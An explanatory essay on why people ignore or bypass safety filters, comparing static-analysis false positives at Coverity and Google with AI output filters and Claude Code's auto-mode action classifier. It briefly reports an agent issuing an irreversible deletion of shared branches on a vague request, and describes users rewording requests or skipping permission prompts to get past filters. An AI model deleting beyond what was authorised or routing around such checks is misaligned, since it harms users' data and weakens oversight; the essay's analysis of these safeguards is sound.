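# Why users ignore or bypass safety filters on AI outputs: lessons from static analysis warnings

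## Static analyzers, output filters and how false alarms are counted

Companies that offer AI models often put safety filters around them. An output filter is a separate check that can block, replace or flag what a model writes or does. These filters stop some harmful outputs but also harmless ones, and users who run into too many false alarms may ignore the filter, turn it off, work around it or switch to another provider.

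Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem for more than two decades. Their companies run static analyzers, programs that inspect source code without running it and report likely faults. Developers acted on some of these warnings and ignored many others, and engineers at several companies published accounts of which warnings people heeded and why. That record is much longer than any for AI filters. How well it applies to AI filters depends on what the two kinds of alarm have in common, and on counting their errors in the same way.

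### What a static analyzer does

A simple case comes from *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, an account by engineers at the company. It concerns two lines of Java that differ only in the order of their parts:

```java
checkNotNull("uid was null", uid);   // what the developer wrote
checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null");   // what the developer meant
```

The function `checkNotNull` stops the program with an error message if the first value it is given is missing, or "null". In the faulty line, the message comes first. A fixed piece of text is never null, so the check always succeeds and a missing user ID passes through unnoticed. The program still compiles and usually runs as normal. Error Prone, an analyzer that Google built on top of the Java compiler, finds the mistake by comparing the shape of the call with a known bad shape. Pattern-based checks like this one rely on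 the form of the code or text and take little account of context.

Other analyzers work out what a program could do across many procedures. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* gives an example from Infer, an analyzer Facebook runs on its mobile apps and other code. Infer reported that a variable in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, could be null at the point where the program relied on it. The reasoning took 61 steps across several procedures. The warning was correct, and the OpenSSL developers fixed the fault. But a 61-step trace takes more work to check than the swapped arguments above, which a developer can confirm at a glance.

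Both kinds of analyzer make mistakes because neither runs the program. An analyzer may warn that a value could be missing when another part of the system guarantees that it never is. A warning about something correct or harmless is called a false positive.

### What an output filter does

Google Cloud's documentation, *Safety and content filters*, describes how the filters on its Gemini models score a reply for the probability and severity of harm in categories such as harassment and dangerous content. If a score reaches the threshold, the filter removes the reply's content and returns a code that gives the reason. The filter acts only on the model's output, sends the model no feedback and does not change its behavior.

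ChatGPT users ran into a crude filter of this kind in late 2024, when they found that the chatbot could not write the name "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that a request for the name brought up an error message and ended the chat, so users had to open a new one. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, traced the behavior to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. The filter also cut off replies that contained the names Jonathan Zittrain or Jonathan Turley, whatever the context. According to ZME Science, OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The filter matched a pattern, as Google's `checkNotNull` check does, but a match for Google's pattern is almost by definition a real fault, while a name alone is very weak evidence of harm.

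Coding agents need a filter on actions as well as on text. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, lets a model edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a trained model that checks the riskier commands before they run and classifies them as allowed or not allowed. In one incident from the company's log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code). The agent searched the shared server for matching branches and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

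After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. It stops and brings in the user after three denials in a row or 20 in one session. Most false positives therefore make the agent retry once, whereas the ChatGPT users lost their conversation. The design now reaches many people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced it as the default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

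### Four responses to an alarm

People who distrust an alarm or find it a nuisance ignore it, suppress it, reword or reroute the request, or stop using the product.

Ignoring an alarm means leaving it in place and carrying on. False positives are only part of the cause. The Google engineers list six reasons why developers ignore warnings or do not use the tools at all: they distrust the results, the tool does not fit into their daily workflow, they cannot act on the warning, the fault is possible in theory but never shows up in practice, the fix takes too much effort, or they do not understand the message. For this reason Google counts any warning after which a developer took no positive action as an "effective false positive", even if the warning was right. Users can ignore an alarm only if it leaves them a choice. They can click past a permission prompt or a warning label, but they cannot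 ignore a filter that has already removed the reply's content.

A suppression is an instruction, such as a code comment or a settings rule, that stops a warning from appearing again. AI products have close equivalents. Google Cloud customers can switch off the configurable filters, which are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Claude Code users can write rules that always allow certain commands, or start the program with a flag that skips every permission prompt. Suppressing a warning goes further than ignoring it because it also removes future alarms, including correct ones.

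To stop an alarm, a developer rewrites correct code in a form that the analyzer accepts, and a chatbot user rephrases the question or takes it to another model. NDTV reported that ChatGPT users tried several rewordings to get the chatbot to say the name "David Mayer" and failed. Such attempts look much like an attack in a company's logs, although most of the users were probably just curious.

Quitting is the hardest response for a tool's makers to detect, because people who have quit trigger no more alarms. *Two models of developer response to false positive warnings* (2010), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, observes that developers often stop using an analyzer after too many false positives, and that they tend to read an absence of warnings as a sign of good code rather than a failure of the tool. An analyzer that misses faults but raises few warnings can therefore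 keep users who would abandon a noisy one that finds those faults.

Three of these responses already appear in a one-page 2005 paper by Andy Chou, a co-founder of the analyzer company Coverity. In *False positives over time*, Reid summarises the paper's options for dealing with false positives, which include annotating the code, changing the code, disabling particular checks and dropping the tool. Chou's main observation is that if people leave false positives alone, the list of warnings gets less reliable over time, even if the analyzer does not change. Developers fix the real faults, which then disappear from the list, and the false positives stay.

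### Precision and the base rate

Four quantities are needed to describe how often an alarm is wrong.

- The base rate, *b*, is how common harmful or faulty items are among everything checked.
- Recall, *r*, is the share of truly harmful or faulty items that set off an alarm.
- The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless items that set off an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right.

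The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and the two fields do not always use the terms in the same way. When developers of static analyzers quote a "false positive rate" of 10% or 20%, they often mean that this share of the warnings is wrong, a precision of 90% or 80%. Builders of AI filters usually quote the share of all harmless traffic that the filter blocks. The alarms of a filter that stops one harmless exchange in 2,000 may be much less reliable than those of an analyzer with one wrong warning in ten, even though the filter's figure sounds far better.

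Bayes' theorem connects the four quantities. Out of everything checked, a share *rb* is harmful and sets off an alarm, and a share *f*(1 − *b*) is harmless and sets off an alarm anyway. Hence:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 1 in 10,000 chatbot exchanges (a message and its reply) is harmful, a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A filter with 95% recall catches 95 of the harmful ones. If its false positive rate is 0.38%, it also stops about 3,800 harmless exchanges, so its precision is 95 out of roughly 3,895, or about 2.4%. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, there are about 500 false alarms and precision rises to about 16%. To reach 90% precision, the filter could raise only 10 or 11 false alarms in the million exchanges, or roughly one for every 95,000 harmless exchanges.

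The two percentages are Anthropic's figures for two generations of its classifiers, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They are refusal rates on real traffic, used here as a stand-in for false positive rates, though some of the refusals may have been correct. If 0.05% is the share of all exchanges that the filter stops, rightly or wrongly, precision in the example rises only from 16% to 19%.

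The base rate and the recall are assumptions, and the base rate matters a great deal:

| Harmful exchanges | Precision at *f* = 0.38% | Precision at *f* = 0.05% | Precision at *f* = 1 in 95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 66% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 16% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 47% |

Recall matters much less than the false positive rate. In the middle row, perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real from 16% to only about 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to about 28%. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist, made this point about intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in a computer network's records, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a small installation with a million log entries and two attacks a day, each attack touching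 ten entries. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected that nobody would react to the alarm any more at that level, but he did not test this on people. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most detectors that look for unusual behavior still raised false alarms on about one harmless event in 100, with rare exceptions near one in 1,000.

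Test results can hide all this. Developers often test a filter on a set with many harmful examples, because they need enough of them to measure recall. On a set that is half harmful, the filter with a 0.38% false positive rate would have precision above 99%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report precision and recall for rare threats, but warns that both can mislead when the test set contains too many threats.

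False alarm rates are also hard to measure in real use. The Facebook engineers decline to state a false positive rate for their analyzers because people would have to judge every report while the code keeps changing. Filter operators may also find too few harmful exchanges to estimate the base rate. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 contains an average of only 0.5 harmful ones.

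An individual user notices how often the filter interrupts. If false alarms occur independently at a rate *f*, the chance of at least one in *n* exchanges is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. In a session of 40 exchanges, that chance is about 2% at a rate of 0.05% and about 14% at a rate of 0.38%. Someone who has one such session every working day, 250 days a year, would meet about five false alarms a year at the lower rate and 38 at the higher. In practice, false alarms cluster around certain subjects, so most people would see fewer than the average, while a chemist or a security researcher could see many more.

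Small false alarm rates also add up quickly for agents, because they take many actions per session. Auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17% of a small sample of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts from one customer's engineering team since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. That figure includes both correct and mistaken denials, so it doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong.

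### Where analyzers and filters differ

Analyzer warnings and AI filters differ in whom the alarm protects, whether the user may override it, whether some users are adversaries, and how rarely the problem they check for occurs. These differences limit how far findings about one apply to the other.

An analyzer's warning protects the developer who reads it, or at least that developer's product. The developer sees both correct and incorrect warnings, and can learn from the correct ones that the tool is useful. A filter against weapons information protects third parties. Its correct alarms go to people with harmful aims, who gain nothing from them, so every alarm an honest user sees is false, whether the filter's overall precision is 2% or 90%. Better precision helps honest users by interrupting them less often, but it cannot give them a reason to trust the filter, as a useful bug report does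 for an analyzer. Auto mode is closer to an analyzer in this respect, since the files and branches it protects usually belong to the user or the user's employer.

Developers can normally overrule an analyzer, although some companies turn selected warnings into errors that stop the build. AI providers have both adjustable and fixed filters. Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings*, which documents the same Gemini models for app developers, lists filters that developers can adjust and built-in protections that nobody can disable, which cover severe harms such as child exploitation and dangerous weapons. A user annoyed by a fixed filter can't ignore or suppress it, but can still reword the request, take it to another service or stop using the product. Evidence about suppressed warnings is little help in estimating how often people do these things.

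Some people who trigger an AI filter are trying to get past it, and they change their methods when one stops working, whereas developers rarely write bugs to evade an analyzer. A filter's recall figure therefore goes out of date in a way that an analyzer's usually does not. Sharma and colleagues measured a refusal rate of over 95% on attacks kept out of the training data, but Cunningham and colleagues later found new kinds of attack that got past that generation of classifiers. Attackers also make it harder to help everyone else, because explaining a block as clearly as an analyzer explains a warning to a developer who needs to fix the code can show an attacker what to change.

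Ordinary faults in code are common, and Google's engineers voluntarily fix thousands of reported problems a day. Suppose that 1 item in 100 is faulty. An analyzer with a recall of 95% then reaches 90% precision at a false positive rate of about 1 in 940, roughly a hundred times the rate of 1 in 95,000 that the chatbot filter needed. The Facebook engineers tolerate more false positives from checks for security and privacy faults than from advice on style, because missing such a fault can do much more damage. The provider of an AI model may accept a precision of 16%, or even 2%, for the same reason. But at Facebook the people who put up with the extra false positives work for the company that benefits from the caution, and many of them are security specialists whose job is to sort through alarms. Chatbot users have no such job, and most of them will never see the harm that the filter prevents.

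## Coverity: how false alarms cost an analyzer its users' trust

Coverity started selling a static analyzer in 2002, and by December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it. Bessey and colleagues (2010) write in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that, in their experience, an analyzer easily runs into trouble once more than 30% of its reports are false. They aimed for less than 20% from "stable" checkers, where a checker is the part of an analyzer that looks for one kind of fault. Both figures are shares of the reports, so they correspond to a precision of 70% and 80%.

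The percentages matter less than the process behind them, because users can lose trust in an analyzer even when its reports are right.

### How correct reports come to count as false

Coverity sold its analyzer through trials. An engineer set it up at a potential customer's site, ran it over up to 20 or 30 million lines of code, and presented the results at a meeting soon afterwards. Nobody had time to pick out the good reports first. The people at the meeting often knew little about how the analyzer worked, and they typically called any report that confused them a false positive.

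Some of the reports they rejected were clearly correct. In the programming language C, an array of ten items has positions 0 to 9, and a program that writes to position 10 overwrites whatever comes next in memory. When Coverity's analyzer found a batch of these faults, a programmer replied that the language standard allows writing one past the end. The standard doesn't allow this, but after a heated argument the programmer still disagreed.

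From there the loss of trust can feed itself:

1. The analyzer reports a real fault that takes some effort to understand.
2. A developer doesn't follow the explanation and marks the report as false.
3. The developer now trusts the analyzer less and gives its next reports less time.
4. With less time, the developer understands fewer of the hard reports, marks more of them as false, and trusts the analyzer less again.

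Reports that really are wrong lower trust in the same way, and they also make real faults harder to find. Suppose an analyzer produces 100 reports, of which 15 are wrong and 20 are right but hard to follow. Its makers count 15% as false, which meets Coverity's target. If developers also reject the 20 hard ones, they see a false-positive rate of 35%. Even if the makers removed all 15 wrong reports, developers would still reject 20 of the remaining 85, or about 24%. Coverity's engineers at first expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but they gave up that idea because of this cycle.

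Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, found the same difficulty with understanding reports. They interviewed 20 people, 16 of them developers at one large company and four graduate students with industry experience, and watched most of them use an analyzer. Nineteen said that many analyzers fail to explain what the problem is, why it matters or what to do about it. Fourteen complained about how analyzers present their output, and some thought better presentation would make false positives and long lists less of a burden. The interviews show why people may ignore a correct warning, but the sample is too small to show how often they do. Johnson and colleagues also did not ask what rate of false positives people would accept.

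### The first reports and the foolish ones

An average also doesn't show the order in which the reports arrive. Bessey and colleagues noticed that people tend to decide the tool is no good if the first few reports are false. They tentatively suggest that three false reports are enough.

An analyzer's false reports cluster within code bases, because one company's unusual coding habit can set off the same mistaken report throughout its code. Even if an analyzer has a good average across hundreds of customers, the first reports a few of them see can all be false. If false reports were spread at random, the first three would all be false less than 1% of the time for an analyzer with 20% false reports, and about 3% of the time for one with 30%.

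Obviously wrong reports did extra damage because they made people doubt that the analyzer could handle anything harder. They also weakened support for the tool inside the customer's company. An expensive tool needs someone with influence there to argue for it, but that person often has at least one enemy, who benefits when a false positive is silly enough to become a joke.

### What Coverity gave up to keep trust

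For many years Coverity left out checkers for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. Its engineers could find such errors without too much difficulty, but they struggled to explain them to many users. They reasoned that a user checking a report would have to repeat the analysis by hand, however complicated it was. Users never saw the analysis that removed false reports, so Coverity could take it far beyond the research program it had started from. When the company had to choose between finding more faults and raising fewer false alarms, it typically chose fewer false alarms.

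Customers also wanted the results to stay the same from one release to the next, even if the analyzer had improved. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and developers fixed about 1,200 of them. After the company upgraded to version 3.6, the count rose to 3,600. The manager was furious, because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work and because the old version had missed so much. Coverity tried to keep changes in the results below 5% per release, which ruled out many useful techniques, including anything that relied on randomness.

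Trust can decline even if the analyzer never changes, because false reports build up as Chou observed. If 20 of 100 reports are false and developers fix 34 of the 80 real faults, 20 of the remaining 66 reports are false, which is above Coverity's 30% mark. After they have fixed 60, half of the remaining reports are false.

The obvious remedy is to let users mark a report as false and hide it in later runs. Coverity's product does this, but the analyzer has to recognize the same report after the code around it has changed. Chou (2005), in the proceedings of the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools*, reports that Coverity's customers strongly disliked seeing false positives return. They were usually unwilling to change their code to remove a false warning, and Reid points out that a new version of the analyzer can make such changes useless. They also wouldn't add notes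 to the code to guide the analyzer until it had proved good at finding bugs, so a noisy analyzer was unlikely to get the help it needed.

### Which reports Linux developers looked at

Bessey and colleagues tell their story from the seller's side. Guo and Engler (2009), in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, used records of what users did. Between February 2006 and December 2007, Coverity's analyzer scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 77 times and produced 2,125 reports. Developers could voluntarily triage a report, which means investigating it and marking it as a true bug, a false positive or "unsure". They triaged 61% of the reports.

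The kind of fault predicted whether a report got attention better than the age or size of the file or the part of the kernel it was in. Checkers with more false positives generally got less attention, with a rank correlation of −0.49 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Nine checkers produced enough reports to compare the first scan with the later ones:

| Fault the checker looks for | Rank by false positive rate (12 = highest) | Triaged, first scan | Triaged, later scans |
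|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pointer before testing whether it is null | 2 | 65% | 48% |
| Failing to release a resource | 4 | 52% | 56% |
| Reading a variable before it has a value | 5 | 84% | 88% |
| Code that can never run | 6 | 71% | 88% |
| Following a null pointer | 7 | 54% | 46% |
| Writing past the end of a fixed-size buffer | 8 | 74% | 82% |
| Using a negative result without a check | 10 | 36% | 43% |
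| Using memory after releasing it | 11 | 72% | 41% |
| Using a null result without a check | 12 | 72% | 37% |

Developers' attention to the two checkers with the most false positives fell by almost half. Reports from these checkers were presumably about as hard to understand in the first scan as in later ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop well. Guo and Engler attribute it to the false positives developers had seen in the meantime.

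The rest of the table is less consistent. Attention to the first checker also fell, by 17 percentage points, although it had one of the lowest false positive rates. Warnings about buffer overruns, which can open security holes, kept developers' attention despite a fairly high false positive rate. People seem to put up with more false alarms when the fault is serious.

Guo and Engler also tracked individual files from one scan to the next. After developers had marked a report in a file as false, they triaged 56% of the reports in the following scan, compared with 67% after a true bug, 80% after a bug they had fixed, and 50% if they had triaged nothing in the file. Developers were more likely to triage later reports after marking one false than after triaging none, because marking it showed that somebody cared about the file. It is therefore hard to attribute the gap between 56% and 67% entirely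 to lost trust, since files with confirmed bugs may have had more attentive developers.

Developers tended to put off hard reports. One described skipping reports that looked too difficult, or that looked false but were in code too unfamiliar to be sure. Of the reports that developers took more than a year to triage, 54% ended up as "unsure", compared with 17% of the others.

These records support the part of Coverity's cycle in which false alarms make people pay less attention. They can't be used to estimate how many true reports developers marked as false, because the only measure of what was true is the developers' own labels. Even a veteran marked a report about a networking driver as a true bug, then changed it to a false positive a day later. The study is also not fully independent of the company's account, since Engler helped write both.

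### What developers say they accept

Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers on security analyzers and found false positives listed as a recurring problem for developers in more than two thirds of them. Poor output, the next most common complaint, came up about half as often. These are counts of papers that mention a problem, so they don't measure how bad the problem is or what false positive rate is high enough to matter.

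For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen developers at Microsoft and got 375 replies. When asked what share of false results they would tolerate, 90% of developers accepted 5%, 47% accepted 15%, and only 24% accepted 20%. By this measure, an analyzer that just missed Coverity's target would produce too many false results for three quarters of them.

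Other answers in the survey make that conclusion less certain. When developers had to choose, 50.7% preferred to find more real issues at the cost of more false positives, and 49.3% preferred the opposite. Only 9% said they had used analyzers and stopped, mainly because their team no longer required it, they could not find one that fit their needs, or they had moved to a team or company without one. A developer who says 15% is the limit may keep using a much noisier analyzer if the team requires it. The survey also covers a single company, and fewer than one in five of those invited replied.

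Interviews with people who use security analyzers, however, suggest that they will tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a vulnerability. *False negative* (Ami, Moran and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews of about an hour each with 20 practitioners in fields such as car sensors, healthcare and finance, half recruited through an earlier survey and half through professional contacts. Nearly all preferred more false positives to more missed vulnerabilities, and most would accept a share of false reports well above 20%. A healthcare developer would take five false positives to avoid one missed fault, so about 83% of the extra reports could be false. An engineer who worked on car sensors, where a bug could lead to deaths or losses in the millions, said of false positives, "I don't care if there are 10".

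But engineers who saw the same rate of false reports could reach opposite conclusions about a tool. A financial technology engineer was still using an analyzer whose reports were about 80% false, though disappointed that so few of the rest were serious. Another engineer had seen the same rate at a former employer and told the company that the tool was a waste of time. A developer of web server software would not mind reading 100 false positives if there were real problems among them, but had given up on general-purpose analyzers because every report was false. These analyzers flag the processing of certain requests as dangerous, but a web server has to process those requests.

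The interviewees' tolerance for false positives depended on the situation and on whether the tool also found real problems. What they said about false positives did not always match what they did. One developer called them a waste of time but "not harmful in the whole picture", and later described a team that had once bypassed the security checks under extreme pressure. Another participant warned that people may dismiss a new and real problem because it looks like something they have seen before, much as in Coverity's cycle. Ami and colleagues do not claim that their 20 participants represent developers in general.

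Security work may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since a missed vulnerability can do far more harm than a few wasted hours, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. About 40% of the developers in the Microsoft survey called security a top concern. Christakis and Bird reported significant differences between this group and the rest wherever they found them, and they list none for the rate of false positives developers would tolerate. How the question was asked may also matter. People who name a limit in a 15-minute survey don't have a particular missed bug in mind, while the interviewers asked about false positives and missed faults together.

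Attitudes may also have shifted. A 2017 post on the programming blog Eyes Above The Waves describes people on various projects working through long lists of false positives in case some were real. Its author was not sure what had changed.

### Experience rather than a measured cut-off

The 20% and 30% figures come from one company's history, which Bessey and colleagues warn is a single data point. They describe no experiment that varied the false-alarm rate and observed how users responded, so the figures don't establish a threshold at which users lose trust. Their customers also decided which reports to call false and were often wrong, so an outside expert might have counted fewer false alarms. Google uses a limit of 10% but counts false alarms differently.

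Better numbers are scarce because researchers seldom measure how often analyzers raise false alarms. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found 182 papers that gave only a count as evidence that a tool could detect vulnerabilities. Only 43 measured precision, and nine measured the share of harmless items that set off an alarm.

AI filters are therefore unlikely to share Coverity's cut-off, but they may well share the pattern behind it. They are worse off in one way, because honest chatbot users never see a filter's correct alarms about weapons information. Practitioners put up with 80% false reports because the other 20% might be worth having. Honest chatbot users are more like the web server developer, who gave up on analyzers that found nothing real.

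Coverity's experience suggests that early and foolish false alarms from AI filters will damage users' trust more than the average false alarm rate would predict. Two filters might each block one harmless exchange in 2,000, but one makes its mistakes on borderline chemistry questions while the other cuts off replies that contain an ordinary name, as ChatGPT's did with "David Mayer". The second should lose more of its users' trust. Users who can overrule a filter should also be quicker to dismiss a correct block after they have seen a few foolish ones.

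A provider could test this prediction by comparing users who have had the same number of false blocks. If it is right, those whose blocks were obviously silly, or came early on, should leave or switch off the filter more often.

The timing of false alarms may matter less for chatbots than it did for Coverity. With one false block per 2,000 exchanges, spread at random, most people would get more than a thousand replies before their first false block, and by then they would know whether the product was useful. People judged Coverity's analyzer in a single meeting, from its reports alone. A coding agent that asks for permission several times in its first hour is closer to Coverity's situation.

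## Google: from ignored warnings to compiler errors

Coverity had little control over what its customers' developers did with a warning. Google's tool teams worked at the same company as the developers they were warning, so they could change when a warning appeared, who saw it and whether anyone could ignore it. The first three arrangements they tried, between 2006 and 2011, failed.

### Three attempts with FindBugs

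FindBugs, an analyzer by the academics William Pugh and David Hovemeyer, searches compiled Java programs for patterns likely to cause bugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes how a small team called BugBot worked with Pugh to make FindBugs part of Google developers' daily work.

In 2006 Google began running FindBugs over its whole codebase every night and put the results on a dashboard for engineers. The tool found hundreds of bugs in the Java code, but few engineers checked the dashboard. Doing so was not part of their normal work, and those who did had to tell the new warnings from the old ones.

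The team then began to sort each night's new warnings by hand and file bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a company-wide "Fixit" week devoted to FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings (42%) and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640 (16% of those reviewed).

Many of the reported bugs were real but not important enough to fix in code that was already running. False positives don't explain the gap between reports and fixes, since an engineer who filed a report presumably thought the bug was real. A fix can also do harm. In a book chapter on static analysis, Google gives the example of a warning about code that never runs. If a developer responds by adding a call to that code, untested and faulty code may go into use. Sorting warnings by hand also took too much work to continue at Google's scale.

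For the third attempt, the team moved the warnings into code review, where another Google engineer checks every change before it joins the shared code. FindBugs now posted its warnings as comments on the change. Developers could suppress false positives and filter the comments by the confidence level FindBugs assigned them. Google dropped this system in 2011, when it replaced its code review tool. Developers had lost confidence in FindBugs because of its effective false positives, and their personal settings meant that people working on the same code saw different warnings.

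*Tricorder*, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, adds that the comments were often late or out of date. It also describes developers who stopped using a tool after finding that teammates kept adding the faults it warned about. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them ran it just once.

### Fix every instance, then turn on the error

During the same years, the team behind Google's version of Clang, a C++ compiler, had more success. A compiler turns source code into a program that can run, so every developer has to use one. The team found that developers ignored compiler warnings too, so it made its new checks errors instead. An error stops the build until the developer changes the code.

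A new error would normally break every project that already contained the fault. The Clang team avoided this by cleaning up the existing code first, and the team behind Error Prone copied the method for Java:

1. An engineer writes a check, together with a fix that a program can apply.
2. The team runs the check over Google's entire codebase and refines it according to what it flags.
3. A program applies the fix to every existing instance, which produces one very large change.
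4. Another program splits this into small changes that each affect one project, tests them, and sends them to the engineers who own the code.
5. Once the owners have approved the changes and no instances remain, the team turns the check on as a compiler error.

One such check looks for code that shifts a 32-bit number by 32 places, which in Java does nothing. This can happen when a developer changes a variable from 64 bits to 32 without updating the rest of the line. The program still compiles, but the variable no longer affects the object's hash, a number used to look the object up quickly. The Error Prone team fixed 31 instances at Google before the check began producing compiler errors for developers.

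When the team surveyed developers who had received such fixes, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% objected, calling them busywork. Someone else had done most of the work for these developers, whereas the engineers in the Fixit, who were also asked to change working code, had to judge each warning and work out the fix themselves.

### What may stop a build

The Error Prone team set a high bar for compiler errors, because a false one would stop a developer who had done nothing wrong. A check has to meet four conditions:

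- Developers can easily understand it.
- The fix is clear and easy, and if possible a program can apply it.
- It produces no effective false positives.
- It concerns correctness, not style or good practice.

Error Prone's *Criteria for new checks* adds that the fault should occur occasionally but not constantly, since a pattern that appears everywhere is probably harmless. For example, it rejects an error for a common but slightly slow way of creating a number object. The advice would usually be right, but the speed rarely matters and the error would annoy people.

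Error Prone's maintainers apply "no false positives" to code that people really write. They don't guarantee it for every possible program, and they generally set aside complaints about contrived code. A false error on ordinary code gets high priority because it breaks builds.

The standard also depends on whose code it is. Error Prone's *Bug patterns* explains that the maintainers test experimental checks on Google's codebase before turning them on by default. Apache Lucene, an open-source search library, starts with every check off and turns on only those its developers choose. Most of the checks left off concern libraries and features that Lucene doesn't use, but its developers label at least three of Error Prone's default errors "noisy". According to a comment in Lucene's configuration file, most of the checks "are not useful for non-google software".

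Many serious faults can't meet the conditions for a compiler error, often because the fix can't be automated. Google shows these in code review, through its Tricorder platform. The checks must still be easy to understand and act on, but the fixes may take more thought, and the checks may cover style if it really affects code quality. Google allows up to 10% of the warnings to be effective false positives. Analyses with higher rates can go into engineers' code-browsing tool, where only people who ask for the results see them.

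| Where the warning appears | What it does to the developer | Effective false positives allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Stops the build | None |
| Code review | Adds a comment that the author can decline in front of a reviewer | Under 10% |
| Code browser | Nothing, unless the developer turns it on | More than 10%, if a specialist team sorts the results |

Developers whose code is under review expect imperfect comments and are already prepared to make changes. The same comments can be a nuisance earlier. A developer who has temporarily disabled part of a program to find a bug doesn't want an error about code that never runs, even though the error is correct. Facebook's engineers saw more directly that timing matters when they showed developers the same warnings at two different moments.

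The 10% limit has a weaker basis than its long use suggests. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that Sadowski, its first author, chose the figure "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers and to match the cut-off at other companies. The article names Coverity as one of these companies, but Coverity's engineers wrote of a target of less than 20%.

### What the clicks measure

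Each Tricorder warning comes with buttons. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with it, and either of them can click "Not useful". If the warning includes a fix, the author can apply it with another click. Sadowski and colleagues define an analyzer's not-useful rate as:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and developers clicked "Not useful" 250 times a day. "Not useful" therefore made up a little under 4.8% of these clicks. Authors also applied about 3,000 fixes a day, and counting those as favourable responses would lower the share to about 3%. Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives at just below 5%.

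However, most people who ignore a warning don't click anything, so click counts leave out many effective false positives. Over 90 days in the platform's early years, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 warnings a day, of which less than 1% got a click (716 "Please fix" and 48 "Not useful"). Tricorder hid most of the others because they concerned lines the author hadn't changed, and Google had no way to measure how many of the rest anyone saw. Click counts also leave out some successes, since many authors fix a problem before the reviewer gets to it.

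AutoCommenter, a newer AI reviewer that comments on breaches of Google's coding guidelines, shows how far clicks and behavior can differ. In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) report that more than 80% of the clicks on its comments were favourable. But after comparing code before and after review, they estimated that developers resolved only about 40% of the comments. By the original definition, around 60% were effective false positives, at least three times the share of unfavourable clicks. The estimate is rough because it relies on a manual check of only 40 cases.

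The other tool, Auto-Diagnose, uses AI to explain why a test failed. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports 517 feedback clicks from about 225,000 runs. Of these, 436 were reviewers asking for a fix. The other 81 came from the developers who had to deal with the failed test, of whom 51 found the diagnosis helpful and 30 did not. Those 30 "Not helpful" clicks were 5.8% of all clicks but 37% of the developers' clicks. Even so, Auto-Diagnose ranked 14th of 370 tools on this measure. Ziftci and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to report a bad experience than a good one, which would mean the clicks overstate developers' dissatisfaction.

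The not-useful rate therefore works better as a measure of annoyance, which is how Sadowski and colleagues describe it, and as a way to find the analyzers that annoy people most. A rate of 5% doesn't mean that developers acted on 95% of the warnings.

### When Google disables an analyzer

Under the original rules, an analyzer went on probation when its not-useful rate reached 10%, and its author had to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team could turn it off immediately. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a stricter rule, under which the team disables any analyzer above 10% until its author improves it. The team has rarely had to disable an analyzer permanently, but it has several times disabled one temporarily so that the author could revise or remove the noisiest checks.

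Google still uses the limit, but as a guideline. Before releasing AutoCommenter to all its developers, Google aimed for 80% favourable clicks, which allows 20% unfavourable ones, twice the usual limit of 10%.

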